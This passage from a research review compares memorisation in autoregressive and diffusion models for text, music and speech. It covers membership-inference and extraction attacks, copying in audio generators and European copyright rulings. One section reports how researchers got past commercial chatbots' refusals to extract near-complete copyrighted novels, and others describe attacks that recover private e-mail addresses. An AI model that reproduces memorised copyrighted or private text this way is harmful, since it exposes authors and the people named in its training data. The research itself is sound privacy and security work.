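Wang and Asokan consider this attack impossible on autoregressive models, which can't generate a prompt from the answer that follows it. An attacker could still adapt the ranking method by generating many possible prompts and keeping the one that makes the known answer most probable. This would be much less direct, because the correct prompt would have to be among the candidates.

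### Which decoding settings expose more

The decoding settings that balance speed against quality also affect leakage. Wang and Asokan varied them on the LLaDA model fine-tuned on Enron:

- With more sampling steps, LLaDA recovered more addresses, in line with the theorem.
- Larger blocks also increased recovery, while very small ones, which make LLaDA generate almost like an autoregressive model, limited it.
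- Keeping the predictions in which the model had the most confidence exposed far more than keeping random ones.
- Temperature had little effect below 1, and greedy decoding usually exposed the most.

LLaDA leaked less when smaller blocks forced it closer to left-to-right generation, which is evidence against treating that order as the upper limit for copying. A memorised word near the end of a gap may be easier to recover than the first one, and large blocks let the model fill it in first.

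Within a single generation, recovery rose over roughly the first 30 steps and then levelled off. Wang and Asokan suggest that the model's mistakes accumulate in the text until the remaining blanks no longer have the context they had in training. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, which considers only runs in which every earlier token is correct.

A company that offers a model as a service without releasing its weights could therefore reduce leakage by using fewer steps or smaller blocks, although fewer steps also make the text worse.

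### Later training doesn't erase the data

Developers often fine-tune a model on their own documents and then train it to follow instructions. To test whether the second stage removes what the model memorized in the first, Wang and Asokan trained the Enron version of LLaDA further on prompts and answers unrelated to the e-mails. The model then leaked fewer addresses, but still many. In three of the four tests, it leaked about as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more.

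One suggested explanation is that e-mail addresses resemble ordinary language, so later training partly overwrites them, while phone numbers have little in common with the new data. The study that suggested this didn't test it.

Other kinds of later training can make leakage worse. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) trained three instruction-tuned language models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, to answer harmless factual questions. Afterwards, all three disclosed more of the Enron addresses they had already memorised. They never produced any decoy addresses that hadn't been in their training data, so they were recalling real addresses. Reasoning ability and refusals changed little, so the usual checks before a release could miss the problem.

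### Membership inference with many masks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, developed a membership attack called SAMA. The attacker needs the fine-tuned model's predictions for chosen blanks and, ideally, the version from before fine-tuning as a reference. The attack works as follows:

1. Hide 5% of the document's tokens at random, and have both models predict them.
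2. Draw 128 random groups of ten hidden tokens, and calculate the share of groups on which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss.
3. Repeat this at 15 more masking levels, up to 50% of the tokens.
4. Average the 16 shares with weights in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, since predictions with fewer blanks give a clearer signal.

SAMA counts the groups on which the fine-tuned model improves instead of averaging losses, because fine-tuning can greatly improve the prediction of a few specialist words, even in documents the model hasn't trained on. Suppose the loss on five groups from a training document falls by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and on five groups from a new document by 3.0, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The new document has the larger average improvement, 0.54 against 0.08, but the model improves on only two of its groups, compared with four for the training document.

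A document's score also depends on which tokens the attacker hides. In one test, Chen and colleagues found that changing the mask moved the score by about 0.10, while training documents and others differed by only 0.06 on average. Averaging over 16 masks would reduce the fluctuation to about 0.025 if the masks gave independent results.

Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, use the masks more selectively. Their attack finds the tokens that the original model had trouble predicting, hides them all at once and compares the two models' predictions. To keep a few words from dominating, it limits how much each token can contribute. It takes three passes through a network instead of SAMA's 32. The table shows the share of fine-tuning documents that each attack identified on LLaDA at a 1% false-positive rate:

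| Attack | ArXiv papers | GitHub code | Hacker News posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two models' losses, in Chen's tests | 2.3% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| SAMA, in Chen's tests | 17.8% | 25.9% | 2.7% |
| SAMA, in Jun and No's tests | 28% | 14% | 5% |
| JUMP, in Jun and No's tests | 55% | 32% | 10% |

SAMA's results changed considerably between the two sets of tests, so small differences between attacks mean little. The figures for code may also be too high. A classifier that used only the words in each file found 15.4% of the training files in Chen and colleagues' test, which suggests that the training and comparison files differed in content.

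Jun and No also describe Q-Skew, a 2026 attack by Zhai and colleagues that measures how unevenly the improvement is spread over a document's tokens. If four tokens don't improve and a fifth improves by 2, the average improvement is 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if all five tokens improved by 0.4, but only the first pattern is skewed. SAMA and JUMP limit the influence of such large improvements, while Q-Skew uses the unevenness as a sign of memorisation. Like SAMA, it requires predictions under several masks.

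An attacker with the model's weights can identify more of the training documents. Shailesh K (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, trained a classifier on 46 measurements from a fine-tuned diffusion model with 0.6 billion parameters. The classifier identified 27.4% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.9% for a version of SAMA with only four masking levels. Most of its success came from measuring how the loss changed as more tokens were masked.

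That classifier needs examples whose membership the attacker already knows. Shailesh K avoided this by fine-tuning three other models on different documents and training the classifier on those. The classifier still identified 19.5% of the target model's training documents.

The same experiment casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' expectation, in SAMA, that the fine-tuned model will do better on half the groups from a new document by chance. Fine-tuning on one kind of text usually improves predictions on similar text as well. In Shailesh K's tests, fine-tuning reduced the loss by an average of 1.39 to 2.12 on new documents, depending on the subject, and by 2.19 to 2.75 on training documents. SAMA can still give training documents higher scores, but an attacker can't assume that new documents score 0.5.

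### Does masking make diffusion models easier to attack?

Chen and colleagues argue that diffusion models give attackers many more opportunities than autoregressive models do, because an attacker can hide any combination of tokens, whereas an autoregressive model predicts each token in only one context. But many of these combinations overlap, so the results from testing them aren't independent evidence.

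The SAMA experiments don't compare the two families either. In them, SAMA did better on diffusion models than older attacks, which were mostly designed for autoregressive models. This shows that diffusion models need their own attacks, but not that diffusion models reveal more than autoregressive models trained on the same documents.

Autoregressive models face similar attacks. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also compares a fine-tuned model with the original, and focuses on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. If a document was in the training data, fine-tuning tends to raise the probability of the correct token even when another token remains more likely. In JUMP, too, the clearest signs of membership were in tokens that are hard to predict.

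JUMP had an average AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA when it used both the original model and the fine-tuned one. A version that used only the fine-tuned model scored 0.609, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Attackers have access to both models when a company fine-tunes a public model and publishes the result.

Membership scores also can't replace extraction tests. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the scores don't reliably predict which individual examples an attacker can extract. For example, a membership test may show that a model was trained on a letter even though the model can't reproduce the address in it.

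### Fine-tuning is not pretraining

In both comparisons of the families, and in all the membership tests on diffusion models, researchers looked for text they had added by fine-tuning. The original training data of LLaDA and Dream isn't public, so they had little choice with those models. But fine-tuning trains a model on a small collection shortly before the test, sometimes for several epochs. Pretraining uses far more text, and a given document may appear only once, long before the test.

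Shailesh K cites earlier work in which attacks based on loss mostly failed on the pretraining data of autoregressive models but still worked after fine-tuning. The high figures for SAMA and JUMP therefore apply to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, and may be a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on web pages in the original training set. A diffusion model trained for hundreds of epochs on scarce text could be closer to the fine-tuned case.

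Luo and colleagues could directly compare how much pretraining text the two families leak, because they trained their matched pair of models from scratch on a known collection. They extracted pretraining text from the diffusion model, but compared the two families only on the e-mails added later. The evidence that autoregressive models leak more text applies mainly to fine-tuning data until someone tests both models on the original collection, with a prefix and with context on both sides.

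## Measured copying in music and speech models

No study appears to have trained an autoregressive and a diffusion model on the same recordings and measured how much each one copies. Researchers have mostly tested the two families separately, with different data and different definitions of a copy.

A copy is harder to define in audio than in text because a recording has several parts that can be copied separately. A model can play a training melody on new instruments, which copies the composition but not the recording. A voice-cloning model can copy the sound of a person's voice without repeating anything the person said. A model that reproduces a recording copies the composition, the performance and any voice.

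In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested MixAudio, their own token-based generator, which produces separate instrument parts. They counted a part as a copy if it reproduced a training recording, or a training composition in a different timbre (tone colour), but not if it only shared a stock chord progression. For sound effects, *Generation or Replication* (Bralios, Wichern and colleagues, 2023) left out steady noise and constant tones, which are easy to reproduce without copying anything distinctive.

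### Similarity measures and how they fail

The simplest test compares tokens position by position. The version developed for MusicGen counts a partial match if at least 80% of a clip's coarsest tokens agree with the original. This test can miss a copy that is slightly shifted in time. If the original is 5, 9, 2, 7 and the copy starts one frame late, as 3, 5, 9, 2, no position agrees. The test for MusicLM, an earlier model from Google, instead compares how often each token occurs and treats tokens for similar sounds as close. It can still detect a slightly shifted copy, but it ignores order, so the same tokens in reverse would match perfectly.

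Embedding distance compares clips by using a network such as CLAP, or the music model MERT, to turn each one into a list of numbers. These numbers depend heavily on timbre, so two different tunes played on the same guitar can look like a match.

Audio fingerprints, which phone apps use to identify songs, record distinctive points in the sound. They can identify a recording despite background noise, but a new performance of the same melody has different points. Bralios and colleagues suggested trying fingerprints on generated audio, but none of the studies described here did so.

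Version-identification networks learn to match different performances of one composition, such as an original and its cover. Kim and colleagues compared two of them, CLEWS and their own musicDNA, with the older measures. They generated 994 instrument parts and used four of the measures to flag those closest to the training set. Three listeners judged all 171 parts that at least one measure flagged and confirmed 32 as copies.

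| Measure | Copies found, out of 32 | Parts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS | 22 | 38 |
| CLAP | 1 | 55 |
| Token counts, as for MusicLM | 1 | 33 |
| Token positions, as for MusicGen | 0 | 4 |

MERT also missed most of the copies. The comparison somewhat favours musicDNA, because it helped select the 171 parts and the token tests did not. The listeners also co-wrote the paper.

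Thirty-one of the 32 copies involved recordings that appeared twice in the developers' music collection. MixAudio had received an excerpt of one version as a prompt, and its output matched the other version, which was in the training set. The similarity may therefore have come from the prompt rather than from memorised training data. The remaining copy reappeared in all eight repeat runs when the model also received the original accompaniment, and in none of the eight runs without it. As with text models, the attacker's input can determine whether a memorised example appears.

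### Tests on autoregressive music models

Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *MusicLM*, ran one of the first memorisation tests on a music generator. MusicLM first generates "semantic" tokens, which largely determine the rhythm and part of the melody, and then "acoustic" tokens, which supply the detailed sound. The test covered only the first stage:

1. Pick training clips at random.
2. Give the model a summary of each clip's style and up to ten seconds of its semantic tokens.
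3. Generate the next five seconds (125 tokens) with greedy decoding.
4. Compare the result with the real continuation.

Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, even after a ten-second opening. About 1% matched approximately by token counts. Approximate matches became more common with longer openings, but some occurred with no opening. MusicLM trained on five million clips, so if these rates held for all of them, there would be up to 10,000 exact matches and about 50,000 approximate ones.

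Many of the approximate matches may not be meaningful copies, because the closest ones were very repetitive. Their entropy was 1 bit per token, equivalent to two equally common tokens, compared with 4.6 bits, or about 24 tokens, for the average sequence. Even where the semantic tokens match exactly, the second stage can produce a different sound, so the test measures copied musical structure more than copied recordings.

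*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), the MusicGen paper, ran a similar test on models with 300 million to 3.3 billion parameters, using 20,000 training clips. It presents the match rates only as curves. Both tests compared each output only with the song it was supposed to continue, so they would have missed a passage copied from any other training song.

*YuE* (2025) reports a tougher test of a newer autoregressive song model, also called YuE. Its developers gave the model 30 seconds of a training song and the original lyrics, a combination likely to bring out memorised music. They then used a version-identification network to compare 1,200 outputs with 1,200 training examples. The outputs were much less similar to the training songs than known covers are to their originals. But the developers compared the overall spread of similarity scores, with attention to the top 1%, and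 a handful of copies among 1,200 songs would hardly change that spread.

*ChatMusician* (2024) reports exact matches for 0.02% of training examples in a language model that writes music as text notation. It gives the sample size as 500, where a single match would be 0.2%, so at least one figure must be wrong.

### Tests on diffusion models

Bralios and colleagues measured how copying changes with the amount of training data. They used TANGO, a latent diffusion model that generates sounds from text, and AudioCaps, a collection of about 45,000 captioned ten-second clips. They trained two more versions, one on 1,000 clips and one on 5,000, for as many steps as the full model. Then they generated one clip from every training caption, searched for close matches and listened to the candidates.

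They searched for matching training clips using CLAP and mel spectrograms. Some sounds, such as rain, resemble many others, so they corrected each clip's similarity score by subtracting half its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in an unrelated collection. Suppose a rain clip has a similarity of 0.90 to a training clip and an average of 0.88 to its unrelated neighbours, while a dog's bark has 0.80 and 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.46 for the rain and 0.60 for the bark, so the bark is the more suspicious match.

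| Training clips | Share of outputs that were near-copies |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 90% |
| 5,000 | At least 1.1% |
| About 45,000 | About 0.05–0.1% |

The fall in copying is consistent with the theory that a larger dataset delays copying. But it doesn't separate the effect of dataset size from that of repetition, because the model trained on the smallest dataset had processed each clip about 45 times as often as the model trained on the full dataset.

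The lower two figures could be well below the true rates. With 5,000 training clips, the mel search found 31 copies and the CLAP search found 28, but only two copies turned up in both. If the searches worked independently, that overlap would suggest roughly 430 copies in all (31 × 28 / 2), or about 9% of the outputs. This estimate is probably too high, because the searches tend to find different kinds of copy. The mel search matches clips that have energy at the same pitch and time, and once matched a sneeze with a burp. The CLAP search matches clips with similar meaning, such as one snore with another.

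*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) also found that copying increased with longer training, in a diffusion model that generates notes instead of sound. Its test for copying uses the two nearest training melodies, much like the test Bonnaire and colleagues used on faces. The share of memorised songs rose from 20% after 140,000 training steps to 55% after 170,000.

The Stable Audio developers looked for copies and reported none. For *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), they identified 5,566 repeated recordings in the training set, generated music from the matching prompts and 586 others, and listened to the 50 outputs closest to the training data. For *Stable Audio Open* (2024), they also used 11,000 random training prompts. They found close matches only for simple sounds, such as a storm or a steady 1,000-hertz tone. In both audits, they used CLAP to choose which outputs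 to listen to. CLAP found only one of the 32 copies in Kim's test, so they could easily have missed copies.

### Steering away from training clips

A later experiment did find that Stable Audio Open produced clips closely resembling its training tracks. In *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025) grouped 6,000 of the tracks by sound and caption, then chose 60 from the densest parts of the groups, where they expected copying to be most likely. In one example, the generated clip followed the original almost moment for moment.

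Their remedy, anti-memorisation guidance, changes the sampling and leaves the weights alone. At each step, the software estimates the finished clip and finds the nearest training clip with CLAP. If the similarity exceeds a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, it adds up to three corrections:

- It weakens the prompt, in case a very specific prompt is bringing out the copy. At a similarity of 0.6, for example, the guidance weight falls from 7 to 3.4.
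- It uses the training clip's caption as a negative prompt.
- It calculates which change to the unfinished sample would most reduce the similarity, and pushes the sample that way.

| Corrections used | CLAP similarity to training data | MERT similarity | Match to prompt | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Weaker prompt | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Training caption as negative prompt | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
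| Push away from the training clip | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Lower scores are better on every measure except the match to the prompt. In Messina and colleagues' results, that match falls by more than half, although they conclude that the method reduces copying without harming quality or the match to the prompt. The push away from the training clip provides nearly all the benefit, and adding the other two corrections mainly weakens the match to the prompt. FAD improved slightly, but the Kernel Audio Distance, a newer measure of audio quality, got slightly worse.

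The drop in similarity is also less impressive than it looks, because the method directly reduces the same CLAP score used to evaluate it. MERT similarity fell much less. Since CLAP depends heavily on timbre, the method might change the instruments and leave a copied melody in place. Nobody ran a listening test to check. The method also needs a searchable copy of the training set to generate each clip, which suits a company's own service better than a model that anyone can download.

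### Membership and dataset inference

Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, applied attacks from earlier work on images and text to two autoregressive and two diffusion models. AudioGen, AudioLDM2 and TANGO generate sound, while FIGARO writes notes. The table gives the best result of any single attack, followed by the number of items needed to show that a whole collection was in the training set:

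| Model | Kind | Parameters | Training data | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Items for dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | Autoregressive | 285 million | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 1.4% | 900 |
| FIGARO | Autoregressive | 88 million | 176,000 note files | 0.52 | 1.2% | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | Diffusion | 1.5 billion | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 3.5% | 300 |
| TANGO | Diffusion | 866 million | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 16.7% | 20 |

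For three of the four models, testing whether a single item was in the training data was little better than guessing. TANGO, a diffusion model, leaked the most, whereas autoregressive models were found to leak more in images. But TANGO had trained on only about 130 hours of audio. AudioLDM2, also a diffusion model, trained on about 230 times as much and leaked far less. The amount of training data is therefore a more likely explanation for TANGO's leakage than the model family.

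Dataset inference worked on all four, though the number of clips matters in practice. Twenty ten-second clips are just over three minutes of audio, while 900 are two and a half hours, which a record label could supply but many individual artists couldn't. The test also needs an equal number of similar clips that the developer is known not to have used, and few developers set any aside.

An attack can identify some of a model's training clips even when the model rarely copies them. On TANGO, the membership attack identified about one training clip in six, whereas Bralios and colleagues found near-copies in at most about one output in a thousand.

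*Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which diffusion models for speech resisted membership inference attacks better than text-to-image models did. The paper's own attacks on MuseGAN, an older music generator that is neither autoregressive nor diffusion-based, did no better than guessing.

### Training voices in speech models

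Fine-tuned speech models leak much more. In the closest to a matched comparison in audio, *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the autoregressive XTTS-v2, the flow-matching F5-TTS and the hybrid CosyVoice2 on the same two collections of English speech. Their attack uses only the generated audio. To test whether a model trained on a recording, they have it regenerate the speech, with the recording as the voice sample and its transcript as the text. A model that trained on the recording tends to reproduce its timing and intonation more closely.

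The two versions never have quite the same pace, so the software stretches the generated speech to line up with the original and compares them moment by moment. A small network then turns the comparison into a score. The attacker trains this network using another copy of the public model, which they have fine-tuned on known recordings.

The AUC for single recordings was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the attack still worked when the comparison recordings came from the same speakers. A second attack used three recordings of a person to test whether any of that person's speech was in the training set, even if those three recordings were not. Its AUC was above 0.80 for every model and almost 1 for F5-TTS and CosyVoice2 on a collection of British accents.

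All three models return only sound, so this attack doesn't put autoregressive models at a disadvantage for exposing exact token probabilities. Under these conditions, the flow-matching model was certainly not the safe choice. But the models had different original training data, and Cai and colleagues used each developer's fine-tuning settings, so the results can't isolate the effect of model family.

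These attacks begin with a recording of the person, but a speech model can also drift towards a training voice that nobody requested. *Automatic Evaluation of Speaker Similarity* (2022) calls this speaker leakage and describes it in older systems with several built-in voices. The model uses characteristics that are over-represented in similar training speech instead of those of the requested voice. None of the studies described here measures how often current models do this, or how often they repeat a training sentence unprompted.

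Indirect evidence suggests that newer models retain something specific about their training speakers. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) tried to stop a voice-cloning model, StyleTTS2, from imitating particular people, and found voices from the training data harder to suppress than other voices.

### Which image and text findings might carry over

The link between copying, dataset size and training time probably holds for audio too, because the theory doesn't depend on what the data represents and the TANGO experiment fits it. Model size may also affect copying. The smallest autoregressive image models leaked few of their training pictures, and AudioGen is smaller than all but the very smallest of the image models, so we can infer little from its weak membership signal about song generators with billions of parameters.

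Attacks that add up small clues from every token could also work on autoregressive audio models, which have far more tokens per example. A 30-second MusicGen clip has 6,000 tokens, compared with 256 for an image in RAR.

Giving an audio diffusion model the context on both sides of a gap might expose more of its training data, as it did with text. Many of these models can fill a gap in a recording, so an attacker could remove a passage from a song and check whether the model restores it. Tal and colleagues used this set-up in their editing experiments to judge quality, but did not look for memorised music.

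The sizes of the gaps measured in text models can't be applied to music and speech models. An autoregressive text model leaked 13 times as many e-mail addresses as its diffusion counterpart, but that figure depends on exact matches, and a music model can copy a song recognisably without matching a single token. The proof that more sampling steps increase copying applies to masked diffusion, where the model fills in discrete tokens, so it doesn't cover most audio diffusion models, which work with continuous latents. Those models also don't hide random tokens during training, a practice proposed as one reason why diffusion language models memorise less.

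## Copying by products in use: extraction studies and court cases

Extraction studies and lawsuits over released products involve famous novels and songs, and models that millions of people use. They are weak evidence for comparing autoregressive with diffusion models, because the products also differ in size and training data. Many have filters that block copied material, so a failed attempt to extract a book may mean only that the filter worked.

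### Books inside open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can test the model without filters. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight autoregressive models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training.

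The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the correct tokens a probability of about 87% each (0.87^50 ≈ 0.001). This test is stricter than the one Luo and colleagues used for e-mail addresses.

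The table shows how much of two books is in passages that a model reproduces at least 1%, 10% or 50% of the time. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
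| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An average does not show how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, while the heavily memorised ones were often very popular. Passages that several companies' models had all memorised tended to be famous quotations with many copies on the internet.

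Here too, more of a book can be extracted when the attacker supplies a longer opening. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

The extractable share of a book also varied greatly among models of similar size. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B. All three models are autoregressive, yet the highest and lowest shares differ by about as much as the 13-fold gap Luo and colleagues found between their autoregressive and diffusion models. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so the difference may come from the data, the training or both.

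To check that the test wasn't counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran it on books published after the Llama models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came close to the threshold.

They then tried to recover a whole book in a single run. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the opening characters of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The only other input was the next chapter heading, supplied whenever the model would have stopped. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copy scored 0.992. Most of the books they tested couldn't be recovered this way.

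### Books from commercial chatbots

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on four commercial models, run in August and September 2025. Companies train such models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the books anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get past the models' safeguards.

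The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
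| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two books no longer in copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts, on 13 books in all, recovered 10% or less. But even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words.

GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more when they started again at the beginning of each chapter. They used different settings for each model to extract as much as possible, and they explicitly decline to rank the four. The experiment showed that safeguards on products in use didn't reliably stop a model from reproducing a whole novel. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

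No one appears to have run a comparable test on a commercial diffusion language model. Such a test would have to prompt the model with the text on both sides of a gap as well as with the openings of passages, because diffusion models reproduced more training text in laboratory tests when attackers supplied both sides.

### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In November 2025, two European courts ruled, a week apart, on whether a model can itself be an illegal copy of its training data.

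The Munich case concerned an autoregressive model. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions. OpenAI's defence, as reported in SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), was that its models learn only patterns and statistical relationships and that the output depends on what the user enters.

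The court sided with GEMA on copyright, holding that OpenAI reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by delivering them to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). EU law has an exception for "text and data mining", which lets developers copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that this exception covers assembling the training data but not training a model that memorises it. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics, to disclose information about their use and to pay damages. GEMA lost a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

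In the London case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, for using its pictures in training. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claims about training and about the pictures the model produced, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports. The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or dealt in. Justice Joanna Smith decided that it was not, because Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

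### Law, evidence or technology?

The judges applied different laws. In Munich, it was enough that the lyrics were fixed in the weights in a form that someone could make readable again. The London case depended on the meaning of "infringing copy" in the British copyright statute. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if creating its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, whether or not the weights contain any pictures.

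Justice Smith rejected this reading but gave Getty permission to appeal. The High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* describes the dispute as "a pure question of law" that no court had considered before. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins on this argument, Stability could be liable even though nobody has shown that its model memorised any Getty photograph.

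The claimants also presented different evidence. GEMA compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claims about outputs and so no longer had to show that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* did recover about a hundred training pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion, so the London finding is too broad as a technical description of every diffusion model, or even of every picture in Stable Diffusion's training set.

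The technology may have contributed to the courts' opposite results. A claimant would probably find it easier to extract a song's lyrics from a large language model than a given photograph from Stable Diffusion, because most of the photographs known to be extractable had many duplicates in the training data. But the differences in law and evidence are enough to explain the results. A claimant with a near-exact copy from a diffusion model could have brought a much stronger case in either city.

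### GEMA against Suno

In July 2026, the same chamber of the Munich court ruled on a product that uses both methods. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose service generates complete songs, this time over the music rather than the lyrics of six compositions: the disco songs "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool", Alphaville's "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", and the German pop song "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno had trained on millions of complete recordings and accepted that these included the six songs, which it had taken from YouTube by bypassing the site's download protection.

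In LG München I (2026), the court describes Suno's system as containing a generative pre-trained transformer, which is autoregressive, and a diffusion model, and calls the two together "the model". Its finding of memorisation therefore applies to the whole system and doesn't specify which part memorised the songs. The description is not detailed enough to show whether Suno uses the planner-and-renderer design of many other music hybrids.

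To obtain its evidence, GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". It gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 4 to 14 times for each of the other songs. Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so GEMA could choose from about 352 versions of "Atemlos". It submitted the one that showed the copying most clearly and maintained that other versions infringed copyright too, so the number of prompts does not show how often Suno copies the song.

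The judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's request for an independent expert. They found the matches too long and complex to be accidental. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Suno argued that its model's weights hold only learned patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts caused the similarities. The court replied that the prompts contained no musical instructions and that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the result.

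Suno also argued that its model had too little capacity to store its training data. According to Conventus Law, the court found this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs, and research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. This is consistent with the experiments on books, where a model that could store only a small part of its training data still contained a few famous works almost in full.

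An audio model discards detail when it compresses sound into tokens, so it can rarely reproduce a recording exactly. The court decided that copying doesn't require exact reproduction and depends instead on which parts of a work the model retains. The judges compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail. Conventus Law notes that this relaxes the standard in the OpenAI case, where the court had described the lyrics as taken over completely. The looser standard suits music, but it relies more on the judges' own listening.

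### Were the prompts fair?

Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar, accepts much of the court's reasoning but argues in TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno* that courts should be suspicious of prompts that a claimant designs to produce a copy, and should consider how the public uses a service. Few people who want to hear "Rasputin" would ask Suno for it. GEMA answered that users regularly enter the lyrics of existing songs, and the court pointed to YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno.

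The lyrics could have affected the outcome in two ways. They might lead any competent song generator to a somewhat similar rhythm, because the stressed syllables have to fall on suitable beats. They might also prompt the model to reproduce a memorised song, as the opening of a passage can with a language model. Cooper and colleagues' controls suggest a way to distinguish these effects. An expert could give Suno the lyrics of songs released after its training and measure how often the melodies match the originals as closely. If they hardly ever do, the lyrics alone can't explain the matches.

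How often a copy appears mattered more directly to the court. Under German law, "making available" a work means that people can get it whenever they choose. GEMA lost on this point because a user who might need up to 176 attempts doesn't have that choice. It won instead under a broader right of communication to the public. The judges also reasoned that even one similar song in every 176 prompts would affect the market, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in a single month (PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports both arguments).

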